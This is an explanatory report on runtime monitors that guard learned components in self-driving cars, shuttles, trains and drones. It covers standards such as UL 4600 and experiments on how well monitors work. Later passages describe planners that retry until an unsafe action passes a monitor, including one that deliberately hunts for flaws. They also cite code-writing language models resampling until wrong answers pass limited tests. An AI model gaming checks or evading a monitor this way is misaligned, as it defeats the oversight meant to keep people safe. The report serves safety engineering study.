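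A monitor produces fewer false alarms if it can wait for better evidence. Auto GCAS does this in fighter aircraft by acting at the last moment. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its test cars to 25 mph and removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false hard braking. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph but needs 29 metres from 45 mph, so the slower car can wait until a hazard is much closer before braking. However, a car limited to 25 mph is of little use on faster roads.

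### NVIDIA's parallel safety stack

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path for the car, does most of the driving. A "classical" stack, which handles sensing, planning and execution separately, always runs in parallel. NVIDIA says the classical stack's rule-based layer includes automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane-departure warning and blind-spot monitoring.

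Accounts differ on how the two stacks interact, and the difference matters for safety. Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* describes a rule-based guardrail that catches mistakes in the model's planned path before the car drives it, which would make the guardrail a monitor in the Simplex sense. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports instead that the car chooses the safest and most comfortable of the available paths, usually the learned model's. Such a selector protects people only if comfort can never outweigh a safety limit.

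NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described another version in January 2026, in which an evaluator returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). If that confidence comes from the learned model, control will not switch when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. A design could combine all of these mechanisms, but only the first lets the safety stack overrule a path that the model scores highly.

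The car has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Quartz reports that it runs on a single NVIDIA Orin chip. The public descriptions mention no sensors reserved for the safety stack, so glare or a dirty camera could affect both stacks. The radars help because they don't depend on light, but only if the rules can act on a radar detection that the cameras contradict. Acting on such detections tends to increase false alarms.

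The "rule-based" safety stack also appears to rely on machine learning. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the company's driving software builds a "world model" of the car's surroundings with a mixture of deep learning and conventional signal processing, using more than 20 neural networks. NVIDIA lists world-model perception as part of its rule-based layer. The rules may be easy to verify, but they probably act on what learned components have detected, and the emergency-braking monitor had the same problem under ISO 26262.

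The company's documents claim different levels of assurance for different parts:

| Part | Claim | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0 operating system | Conforms to ASIL D | TÜV SÜD |
| Core development processes | Comply with ASIL D | TÜV SÜD |
| Orin chip | Meets ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random faults | TÜV SÜD |
| DRIVE AV driving software | Completed a United Nations assessment for complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland |
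| Classical stack | "Safety-certified", with no level stated | None named |

The last row matters most for architectural credit, because ISO 26262 would require a strict integrity level for the stack that guards the model. An ASIL D operating system can keep one program from corrupting another, but that isn't evidence that the emergency brake recognises pedestrians. Huang told his audience that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety certified, but the certificates listed here cover much less than that.

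NVIDIA also told S&P Global that its software contains tens of thousands of monitors. These detect errors and corrupted results, much as error-correcting memory does, but they wouldn't detect when a network running without faults mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

The shared chip and sensors are easier to accept because this is a Level 2 system, in which the driver must supervise and remains responsible. The design therefore relies on human attention, as Uber's did. Kani told Quartz that the car is in effect telling its driver "you cannot trust me". He said Level 4, which needs no human driver, would require more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar.

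The evidence includes simulation as well as architecture. NVIDIA's head of automotive, Xinzhou Wu, told Quartz that the company runs a million simulated tests a day on 100,000 unique scenarios. That averages ten runs of each scenario a day, which is a good way to check whether an update has broken something that used to work, but a weaker way to discover situations nobody has thought of.

There is no record yet from customers' cars of how often NVIDIA's safety stack overrides the learned model it is paired with, or how often it does so needlessly. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November 2026, lists the system's launch in Germany and the United States for the first half of 2027. The version already on sale in China comes from a collaboration with another company, Momenta.

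### A formula for a safe following distance

A safety stack needs a definition of a dangerous path, and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car starts from the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The smallest safe gap is

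d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops.

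Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least

10 m + 0.4 m + 57.8 m − 25 m ≈ 43 m

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap shrinks from 43 metres to 24. A cautious engineer would assume 4, but in busy traffic other drivers will move into a 43-metre gap, and the car must slow down each time to restore it. The formula does not remove the trade-off between protection and false alarms, but it does express it in numbers that a regulator can inspect.

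A rule this explicit can be checked by mathematical proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to show that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The method also extends the proof to executable code, so a check of this kind could meet a strict assurance level far more easily than a neural network could. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. However, a car that follows them can still be hit by one that does not.

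RSS also depends on accurate measurements of other road users' positions and speeds. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the example above, the formula gives 38 metres instead of 43, and the proof no longer covers the real situation. If they miss the front car, RSS cannot calculate a safe gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites an extension that accounts for uncertain perception, but such an extension needs trustworthy estimates of that uncertainty.

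The Tempe data show how much this assumption matters. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software placed the woman outside the car's path. Any safety rule that relied on that output would have detected no danger, however well proved the rule was. Volvo's emergency brake would have had a better chance of detecting it because the brake used its own radar and camera.

### Developers who rely on one model

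Other developers, most famously Tesla, put most of their effort into a single end-to-end model. The British company Wayve takes a similar approach. Conventional software passes information through separate modules for detection, prediction and planning. NVIDIA itself argues that a unified model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles real situations more holistically. *Navigating San Francisco*, a summary of an NVIDIA video, adds that such a model learns timing and social conventions that programmers find hard to write down. Mercedes-Benz's software chief, Magnus Östberg, told Ars Technica that moving away from a rule-based stack had made parking much faster.

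The Tempe crash gives this argument some support. Uber's perception software kept changing its classification of the woman, but the system was designed to discard her past movements at each change and made no provision for jaywalking. A model trained on whole journeys might have kept track of her, but it might also have failed in a way that investigators could not reconstruct second by second, as they could with Uber's software.

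NVIDIA's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars* describes Wayve's LINGO-1, which uses natural language to make driving models more explainable, and GAIA-1, which generates simulated worlds for developing them. Both may help engineers find faults before release, but neither can stop a car in a dangerous situation. Without a separate monitor, developers cannot take the shortcut of measuring dangerous situations and the monitor's effectiveness separately. They have to show that the learned driver itself is safe enough, or keep a human supervising it.

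Some companies pursue more than one approach. Mercedes-Benz has added Wayve as a partner for a new model, and KrASIA's *Nvidia is reportedly planning a robotaxi project to challenge Tesla, Waymo* describes an internal NVIDIA project built around one end-to-end network. A robotaxi has no driver to supervise it, so a developer who leaves out the second stack must find another source for the safety evidence that stack would have provided.

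## UL 4600: arguing safety for a vehicle with no human driver

UL 4600 is a standard for judging a developer's argument that a vehicle can run safely with nobody supervising it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US non-profit that writes product safety standards, first published it in 2020. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists what the safety case must address, but doesn't prescribe a design or a test.

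Of the three main standards, UL 4600 least fits the common description that they use architecture instead of verification. It has no rule that reduces the evidence required for a learned component when a monitor guards it. A developer may argue for such a reduction, but the safety case must still cover the learned component's data, validation and later changes.

### Prompts, pitfalls and editions

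The project began about five weeks after the Uber crash in Tempe, when Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave a talk at a UL event. His colleague Philip Koopman, who also teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman said "We're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product.

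Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompts, which are hazards, pitfalls and practices that the developer should consider. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and spotting black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman responded to complaints about the standard's length by saying that developers only have to deal with the prompts that matter for their vehicle.

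ASTM F3269 calls for designers to keep the aircraft inside the conditions its guards cover. UL 4600 also requires developers to plan for the vehicle ending up outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. A developer may exclude snow from that domain, but snow may still fall in the middle of a trip without a forecast. In the example that UL (2023) gives, the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and shows with evidence that snow is rare enough there for the risk from such stops to be acceptable.

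Under UL 4600, a developer can't count a safety driver or remote operator toward the safety argument, because UL puts any such credit outside the standard's scope. The attentive operator Uber relied on would have contributed nothing to a UL 4600 case. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the industry's definitions of safety still carry assumptions from human-supervised vehicles, and that removing the driver greatly increases what engineers have to consider.

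UL released a voting draft of UL 4600 in December 2019 and the first edition on 1 April 2020. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third edition added examples for driverless trucks in March 2023. UL had expected to update the standard about once a year, but the third edition was still the latest one sold by the American National Standards Institute in June 2026.

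### Credit that the developer has to argue for

UL 4600 has no equivalent of ISO 26262's table of permitted splits. A developer may bring an ISO 26262 decomposition into the safety case as evidence, but must still argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe.

The search for shared causes is also wider under UL 4600. The "item" under assessment includes off-board functions that help control the vehicle, such as a route planner in the cloud. The developer has to argue that risk is acceptable despite possible defects in hardware, software, communications, engineering tools and infrastructure. If the argument relies on a monitor, it must therefore address any such defect that could disable the monitor and the learned component together, such as a fault in the labelling tool used to prepare test data for both. Dependent failure analysis under ISO 26262 could supply much of the evidence on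 hardware and software inside the vehicle.

UL 4600 also places demands on the learned component. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, describes a section of the standard that covers each stage from sensing and perception through planning to actuation. At each stage, the developer analyses the hazards and explains how the design reduces any risk that isn't negligible. The analysis covers training and test data that may be wrong, incomplete or biased, simulators that misrepresent the world, updates, and changes in the world, such as new kinds of object on the road. A perfect monitor would make many of these questions less pressing, but the developer would have to show that the monitor was perfect.

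### Doer, checker and fallback

Koopman calls the pairing of a learned component with a monitor "doer/checker". He and Wagner set out the conditions for using it in 2016, when they called the two parts the actuator and the monitor. The doer can have a lower integrity level if the checker's level is high enough and the checker detects every dangerous fault in the doer. Something also has to detect faults in the checker, because a checker that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no faults. The basic pattern responds to a fault by shutting both parts down, so a moving driverless car also needs a third part, a fallback that brings it to a safe stop.

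*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a car with all three. The learned doer turns sensor and map data into a proposed path. The checker examines the path and the intermediate results, then either allows the proposal or intervenes. Engineers can score those decisions afterwards against a safety condition they fixed in advance. The checker should have intervened only if continuing would have violated that condition. Engineers should also replay recorded runs with the checker switched on, since an early intervention can change everything that follows.

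It is doubtful that a checker can meet Koopman's second condition on a public road. *Certified Control* (2021) names three properties that a run-time monitor needs and argues that the classic kind is unlikely to have all of them in an autonomous car. It proposes instead that the main controller, the doer, submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing the evidence that the action is safe. A small verified monitor then checks only the certificate. The paper reports a formal verification and a race-car trial on a model of the problem best suited to this approach, detecting obstacles with lidar. Each certificate is in effect a small safety case, which the monitor checks many times a second, but the developer still has to argue at design time that a valid certificate means a safe action.

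### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A case in their notation consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. The writer of a case has to make a vague claim such as "the system is adequately safe" precise, then divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For each division, the writer adds a side claim to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

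They also write down doubts, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a recorded miss by the monitor. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim, such as tests run only in dry weather.

Their monitor template concerns a learned sensor, but its structure also suits a learned planner. For example, a shuttle might carry passengers around a business park at up to 6 m/s (22 km/h), with a neural network proposing a path ten times a second. The checker uses lidar and conventional geometry to look for solid objects within 12 metres along that path, and if it finds one, the fallback brakes to a stop. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the developer sets a limit of one collision with a person per million hours.

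| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the shuttle hits a person no more than once in a million hours | Claims 1 to 6 | All six could be true and still leave out a way of hitting someone |
| **1.** The planner proposes a path that would hit a person no more than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours on the route without such a proposal | Engineers have retrained the planner since |
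| **2.** The checker detects the person in at least 999 of 1,000 such cases | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The dummies all stood upright and in the open |
| **3.** The fallback stops the shuttle within 12 metres | Brake tests with a full load | Wet leaves reduce the grip |
| **4.** The checker is no likelier to fail when the planner does | Separate sensors, computers and power supplies | Heavy rain impairs both |
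| **5.** The shuttle notices if its checker has failed | A test target at the depot each morning | The checker fails at noon |
| **6.** Stopping in the lane is safe | A survey of traffic on the route | The shuttle stops across the fire station's exit |

The two test results support their claims with 95% confidence each, and if claim 4 holds, the developer can multiply the rates:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

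With half a second's delay and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If leaves reduce braking to 2 m/s², it needs 12 metres, which uses up the whole margin and puts claim 3 in doubt. The developer can sweep the road, lower the speed in autumn or move the threshold.

Claim 4 does more damage if it fails. Suppose half of the planner's dangerous proposals come in heavy rain, when the checker misses one person in 50. The accident rate becomes

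10⁻³ × (½ × 1/50 + ½ × 1/1,000) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is ten times the target, and the 3,000 staged encounters would not have revealed it if the weather was dry. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input or a separate computer. They also allow the developer to "justify a level of dependence" and include it in the calculation. ISO 26262 offers no such middle course. In this example the honest calculation misses the target, so the developer might add a rain sensor that suspends the service in a downpour.

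Bloomfield and colleagues would call that sensor an environment guard. The lidar checker is a behaviour guard, because it checks what the learned component does. Their third type, the health guard, checks for signs of trouble inside the component. One version slightly alters the most influential parts of the input and measures how often the output stays the same. Retraining affects some health guards more than others. This one treats the network as a black box, whereas a confidence score the network has learned to produce needs a new threshold after every change to the model.

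They kept machine learning out of the guards in their example because it would not detect pedestrians reliably enough. In 2021, they considered it plausible to claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second, but the shuttle's checker has to detect 99.9%. The checker doesn't need to recognize pedestrians because it stops for any solid object, which is tolerable at 22 km/h in a business park.

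The doubt about the top claim is the hardest to find from the rows, because it concerns something no row mentions. Like the city car in the ISO 26262 example, the shuttle can't stop in time if someone steps out too close ahead, say from behind a parked van 5 metres away. The case needs a seventh claim, that the shuttle slows down wherever someone could be hidden. At 3 m/s it can stop in 3 metres. UL 4600's long lists of prompts are most useful here, because developers won't gather evidence about a hazard they have forgotten. Bloomfield and colleagues say of their own template that the structure is unremarkable and the hard part is the reasoning that justifies it.

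### Testing the argument in service

A safety case is partly a set of predictions, which developers using UL 4600 check in service with measurements called safety performance indicators. According to Fratrik and Nneji (2020), also of Edge Case Research, these indicators show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data match the developer's expectations. When an indicator raises an alert, engineers look for the root cause, which may be in the training data, testing or operating procedures. They then correct the vehicle or the argument.

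Because of the second question, indicators can expose a false claim much sooner than accident statistics can. Suppose 20 shuttles each run ten hours a day. At the target rate they would hit someone about once in 14 years, so a first year without accidents would be only weak evidence that they meet the target. But claim 1 predicts no more than one dangerous proposal in 1,000 hours, or about six a month across the fleet. If engineers reviewed the checker's interventions and found 15 in one month that had stopped a dangerous proposal, they would have strong evidence against claim 1 long before anyone was likely to be hurt, because a month that bad would occur only about once in 700 months if the claim were true.

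This count includes only the dangers that the checker noticed, so fewer interventions could mean that the planner has improved or that the checker has deteriorated. To find out which, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the checker, such as slower, more accurate software that searches the day's recordings for near misses.

### Could it work for trains?

UL intended the standard to apply beyond cars, and Haxthausen and colleagues tried it on trains as a thought experiment. European rail standards forbid AI components above the lowest of four safety integrity levels (SIL 1), but functions such as automatic train protection need SIL 4. The team therefore designed a controller that keeps conventional functions, which existing standards can certify, strictly separate from learned ones such as obstacle detection, which they evaluated under UL 4600. They concluded that freight trains,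 metros and trams of this design could be certified, but that high-speed passenger trains could not, because obstacle detection was reliable only up to 120 km/h.

That evaluation was qualitative, and UL 4600 set no target failure rate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, used a target from the rail literature of no more than one missed obstacle in ten million hours for a slow freight train. A single learned detector could not meet it. Their design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either finds one. A voter then combines the outputs of three such pairs, and it also chooses the safer result if they disagree. Under the paper's assumptions, this design meets the target even with cameras as the only sensors.

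The result depends on the pairs failing independently, but fog affects all the cameras at once, and the paper's fault tree lists fog, snow and sandstorms among the causes of undetected sensor faults. Voting to the safe side also multiplies false alarms. If each of the six detectors reports a phantom obstacle once in 100 hours, and these reports don't coincide, the train will stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

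Other railway researchers were less optimistic. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies the certificate idea to trackside signs. The work is meant to help with verification under UL 4600, but the paper describes full certification as "currently out of reach".

### Who checks the case

The developer first assesses its own safety case, and then an independent assessor reviews it. The assessor may be an employee of the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which Koopman wrote, the development team's own experts make the substantive technical assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. For the shuttle, an assessor could confirm that claim 4 has evidence attached without judging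 the quality of that evidence.

This is weaker than the original proposal for the standard. *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019) held that the approach must include an external assessment process.

The lack of a pass mark is easier to defend. UL leaves acceptable risk and pass/fail criteria out of the standard, and treats how much risk society should accept as a policy question. A standards panel with industry members would be a poor choice to decide that. But until somebody else does, a developer can choose a lenient target and conform by arguing well that the vehicle meets it.

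Outsiders can't easily check which target a developer chose, because the safety case can stay confidential. The assessment report shows how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing the case's contents. A company need not announce conformance. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Conformance also earns no certificate.

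### Users and regulators

UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, says Waymo and Aurora refer to the standard in public accounts of their safety cases. It adds that companies may use the standard as guidance rather than as a certification programme, so a reference to it doesn't show that anyone has assessed the whole safety case. Early supporters included Nissan, Intel, Baidu and several insurers.

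No regulator appears to require conformance with UL 4600. Haxthausen and colleagues say the US Department of Transportation approved it for autonomous road vehicles. The department had a seat on the panel that voted for the standard, but that doesn't make the standard law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, which don't require a safety case.

Some authorities have moved closer to requiring a safety case. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles makes the manufacturer demonstrate to an approval authority, not just to an assessor of its choosing, that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, but the public can't read the evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In 2025 California's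 motor vehicle department proposed to require safety cases from companies seeking driverless permits, and the US road safety regulator proposed a voluntary national programme with independent assessments.

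## A simulated car whose monitor caught less as its driver improved

The shuttle's safety case assumes that the checker detects a person in at least 999 of every 1,000 dangerous proposals. Engineers measured that figure with staged encounters. After they retrain the planner, the figure stays valid only if the new planner's mistakes are no harder to catch. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this kind of assumption on a simulated car and found that it did not hold. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved which kind of monitor keeps its guarantee regardless of the component it guards.

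### Five drivers and one monitor

The driver was a neural network that learned by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team saved the network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor. The monitor contained no machine learning and had its own lidar sensor. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object ahead, and braked hard if the remaining distance was too short.

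Each version drove 2,400 scenarios. The team chose 150 starting points in a simulated town, gave each one a route through 15 other places, and ran every route at four levels of traffic with four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The driver drove each scenario alone until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the driver's recorded commands with the monitor switched on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor had been allowed to brake earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the monitor would have been credited with preventing a crash without detecting the danger. Monitor effectiveness was the share of the driver's crashes that the monitor prevented in the replay.

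These are the results in default traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, driver alone | Monitor effectiveness | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, training cut the driver's own crash rate by 42%, but the car with its monitor crashed about as often as before. In heavier traffic it crashed more often:

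| Traffic | Change in crash rate from stage 2 to 5, driver alone | Same change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −42% | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | −33% | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | −26% | +18% |
| Twice both | −26% | +14% |

Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. An engineer who had measured the monitor's effectiveness at stage 2 and reused the figures at stage 5 would have predicted a fall to 0.107, 39% below the actual rate, and reported that the car had become much safer.

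Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each driver made 600 runs at each traffic level, with at most one crash per run, so a gap of 4% means very little. The average increase of 13% is more convincing but not conclusive. The fall in effectiveness from 0.76 to 0.57 is much harder to explain by chance, even if only 200 of each driver's 600 runs ended in a crash.

Stage 2 also happened to suit the monitor unusually well. The experiment shows that a developer can't infer from a better driver that the car as a whole is better. It doesn't suggest that training is generally bad for safety, since the fully trained driver was safer than the stage 1 driver both with the monitor and without it.

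### Which crashes training removed

In the default figures, the stage 2 driver would have caused 0.50 crashes per km without the monitor, which prevented 0.38 and missed 0.12. At stage 5, the monitor prevented 0.165 and missed 0.125. Nearly all the crashes that training removed were ones the monitor would have prevented.

That explains why effectiveness fell, but not why the car became more dangerous in heavier traffic. If training only removed errors, missed crashes could not have increased. In traffic with twice the vehicles, they rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km as the driver trained, so unless that rise was chance, the later driver more often made errors that the monitor couldn't handle. Terrosi and colleagues don't say what kinds of crashes these were. Perhaps a more confident driver pulls out into gaps that close too quickly for any braking to help.

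Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had predicted both effects. They showed that effectiveness belongs to a monitor and a guarded component as a pair, and has no meaning for the monitor alone. In simplified form,

monitor effectiveness = sum over all kinds of dangerous situation of (share of situations that are of this kind) × (share of this kind that the monitor averts)

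The guarded component determines the first factor in each term, and the monitor determines the second. Retraining the component changes the first factors, and therefore the total, even if the monitor stays the same. According to Popov and Strigini, a change to a component is sure to help only if it corrects some failures without adding new ones. Nobody can guarantee that retraining a network will meet that condition.

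A monitor can catch less as its driver improves even when the two use separate sensors. The simulated monitor had its own lidar and shared no training data with the driver, so a search for shared causes of failure would have found little. But a growing share of the driver's remaining errors were ones the monitor was bad at detecting.

The same theory shows how engineers can overestimate a monitor's effectiveness without retraining anything. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on open roads, where the monitor averts 99% of dangerous situations, and 10% at junctions, where it averts half. Engineers who weight these figures by time would calculate an effectiveness of 94%. But if the driver gets into danger a hundred times as often per hour at junctions, 92% of the dangerous situations happen there, and the monitor averts only 54% of the total. The car would have nearly eight times as many accidents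 as the engineers expected. To avoid this error, they have to weight each figure by how many of the dangerous situations happen in that setting.

Popov and Strigini also describe a case in which effectiveness measured in testing should hold in ordinary use. Engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same type, which makes faults more frequent without changing their mix. This reasoning does not cover faults that engineers plant in software, or the deliberately badly trained networks in the taxiing tests, because these may not resemble real faults.

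### How far the experiment reaches

The simulated car was extremely unsafe. Even its best driver crashed about once every 3.4 km alone and once every 8 km with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature car because it crashed often enough to give them crashes to count, and they present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. A mature driver might change less from one version to the next, but its remaining errors are rare and strange, and a monitor designed for ordinary hazards may be bad at catching them.

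The monitor in the experiment also couldn't do any harm because it could brake only when a crash was two seconds away. It raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, and the simulation ran at ten steps a second. A car that acted on these alerts would brake needlessly every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread. They probably came in clusters, and some may have been early warnings of a real crash, but passengers would not accept this monitor. Engineers would have to make it less sensitive, which would probably make it less effective for every driver. The figures also leave out any rear-end collisions that needless braking would cause.

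All five versions came from a single training run. The team proposed repeating the training to see how often the monitor's effectiveness falls. They also asked whether developers would make the problem worse by training the driver on the monitor's alerts. That is a natural use of the data, but it would teach the driver to avoid exactly the errors the monitor already catches.

Nobody appears to have published a replication. The nearest later work, *Dual Stress* (2026), compared two kinds of monitor on one simulated vehicle, whose conventional controller repeatedly planned a short distance ahead within safety limits. A set of 15 detectors based on distance and geometry caught 47% of the collisions that braking could have prevented. An alarm that measured how strongly the safety limits constrained the controller's plan caught 69%. That alarm depends on quantities that this type of controller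 calculates and an end-to-end neural network doesn't, so it would be harder to keep than the detectors if the controller were replaced.

### What happens when the component can try again

In the experiment, the driver issued one command at a time and did not respond to the monitor. In many newer systems, a planner proposes an action, a monitor accepts or rejects it, and the planner proposes a different action after a rejection.

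Wan and colleagues show that retrying can defeat a monitor that looks accurate. Suppose it wrongly passes each unsafe proposal with probability α. If the planner makes k unsafe proposals and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 5% and independent errors, the chance of an unsafe approval is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This can happen without the planner intending any harm, if it keeps trying until something passes. The chance is higher if the monitor's errors never overlap, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. If the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, the chance stays at 5% however often the planner retries.

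*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a related effect in language models that write code. The researchers let models retry programming tasks until an answer passed a limited set of tests, then checked the accepted answers with a much larger set. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted answer was to be wrong. This was because the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly at hard tasks, where a wrong answer was more likely to pass the limited tests. That cause differs from the one in the formula. When the researchers counted a wrong answer as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy for the four models they examined was to give up after at most five attempts.

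They also found that a larger share of accepted answers were wrong when the model was weaker. This doesn't contradict the driving experiment, because they didn't measure the share of wrong answers that the tests caught.

### Certifying every allowed action at once

Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to work out, before each decision, the whole set of actions it will allow, instead of judging proposals one by one. An action is safe if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the recovery function able to take over afterwards. The planner may choose any action in the set. If it proposes anything else, the recovery function takes control.

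If the set contains an unsafe action, some planner would choose it, and if it contains none, no planner can, so the worst planner's chance of carrying out an unsafe action is exactly the chance that the set contains one. This holds even for a planner that knows the machine's true position, can see the set and deliberately looks for a mistake in it, and such a planner gains no advantage by retrying.

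The drone in the F3269 example needs 0.6 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². Its sensors put it 45 metres from the boundary, with an error of up to 5 metres, so the monitor uses 40. At 15 m/s the drone covers 1.5 metres before the next check a tenth of a second later. That leaves 38.5 metres, and the drone needs about 37 to stop. The monitor can therefore allow every command that keeps the speed towards the boundary at or below 15 m/s. A planner could submit ten thousand proposals without raising the risk, because they all depend on the same position estimate.

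Over a whole mission, the chance of leaving the safe limits is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Here Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range. Each ε is the chance that the monitor miscalculates the set at one of the T decisions, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the recovery function. The learned component doesn't appear in the formula. A poor one makes the recovery function take over more often, which reduces performance but not safety.

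The middle terms add up quickly. At ten decisions a second there are 36,000 in an hour, so a total allowance of one in a million per hour leaves less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for each decision. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random sampling, which makes every ε zero. The range of possible states can also miss the true state. If a monitor tracks 13 independent quantities with a 95% interval for each, all the true values lie inside their intervals only 51% of the time.

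The guarantee also requires that the learned component cannot bypass the monitor. A direct connection to the motors would break this condition, and so would a rule that skips the check whenever the component reports high confidence, because a component that always reported high confidence would never be checked. The component can safely supply information that shrinks the set, such as a list of preferred actions, but it must not supply anything that enlarges the set unless the monitor can verify it.

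### When the monitor can't see clearly

A safe set is useful only if the monitor can tell which situation it is in. Suppose a car drives through fog and the road ahead is either empty or has a child on it. Keeping its speed is safe in one case and not in the other. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows it when the child is there, and β the chance that the monitor refuses it when the road is empty. Let δ measure how well the sensor readings separate the two cases, from 0 if the readings look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

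α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.3 and the monitor must let the car keep moving on an empty road 90% of the time, it will also let the car drive towards the child at least 60% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the monitor would have to stop or slow the car on at least 69% of empty roads. No algorithm can do better with the same readings. Watching for longer helps only if the readings differ between an empty road and one with the child on it.

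Engineers can still make the car safe, but not by having the monitor guess. They can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by fencing the road. They can restrict the car to actions that are safe in both cases, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. If no such action exists, the recovery function has to take over. Each option adds expense or slows the car, and an emergency brake on a city street would often need the last two.

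### Which monitors survive an upgrade

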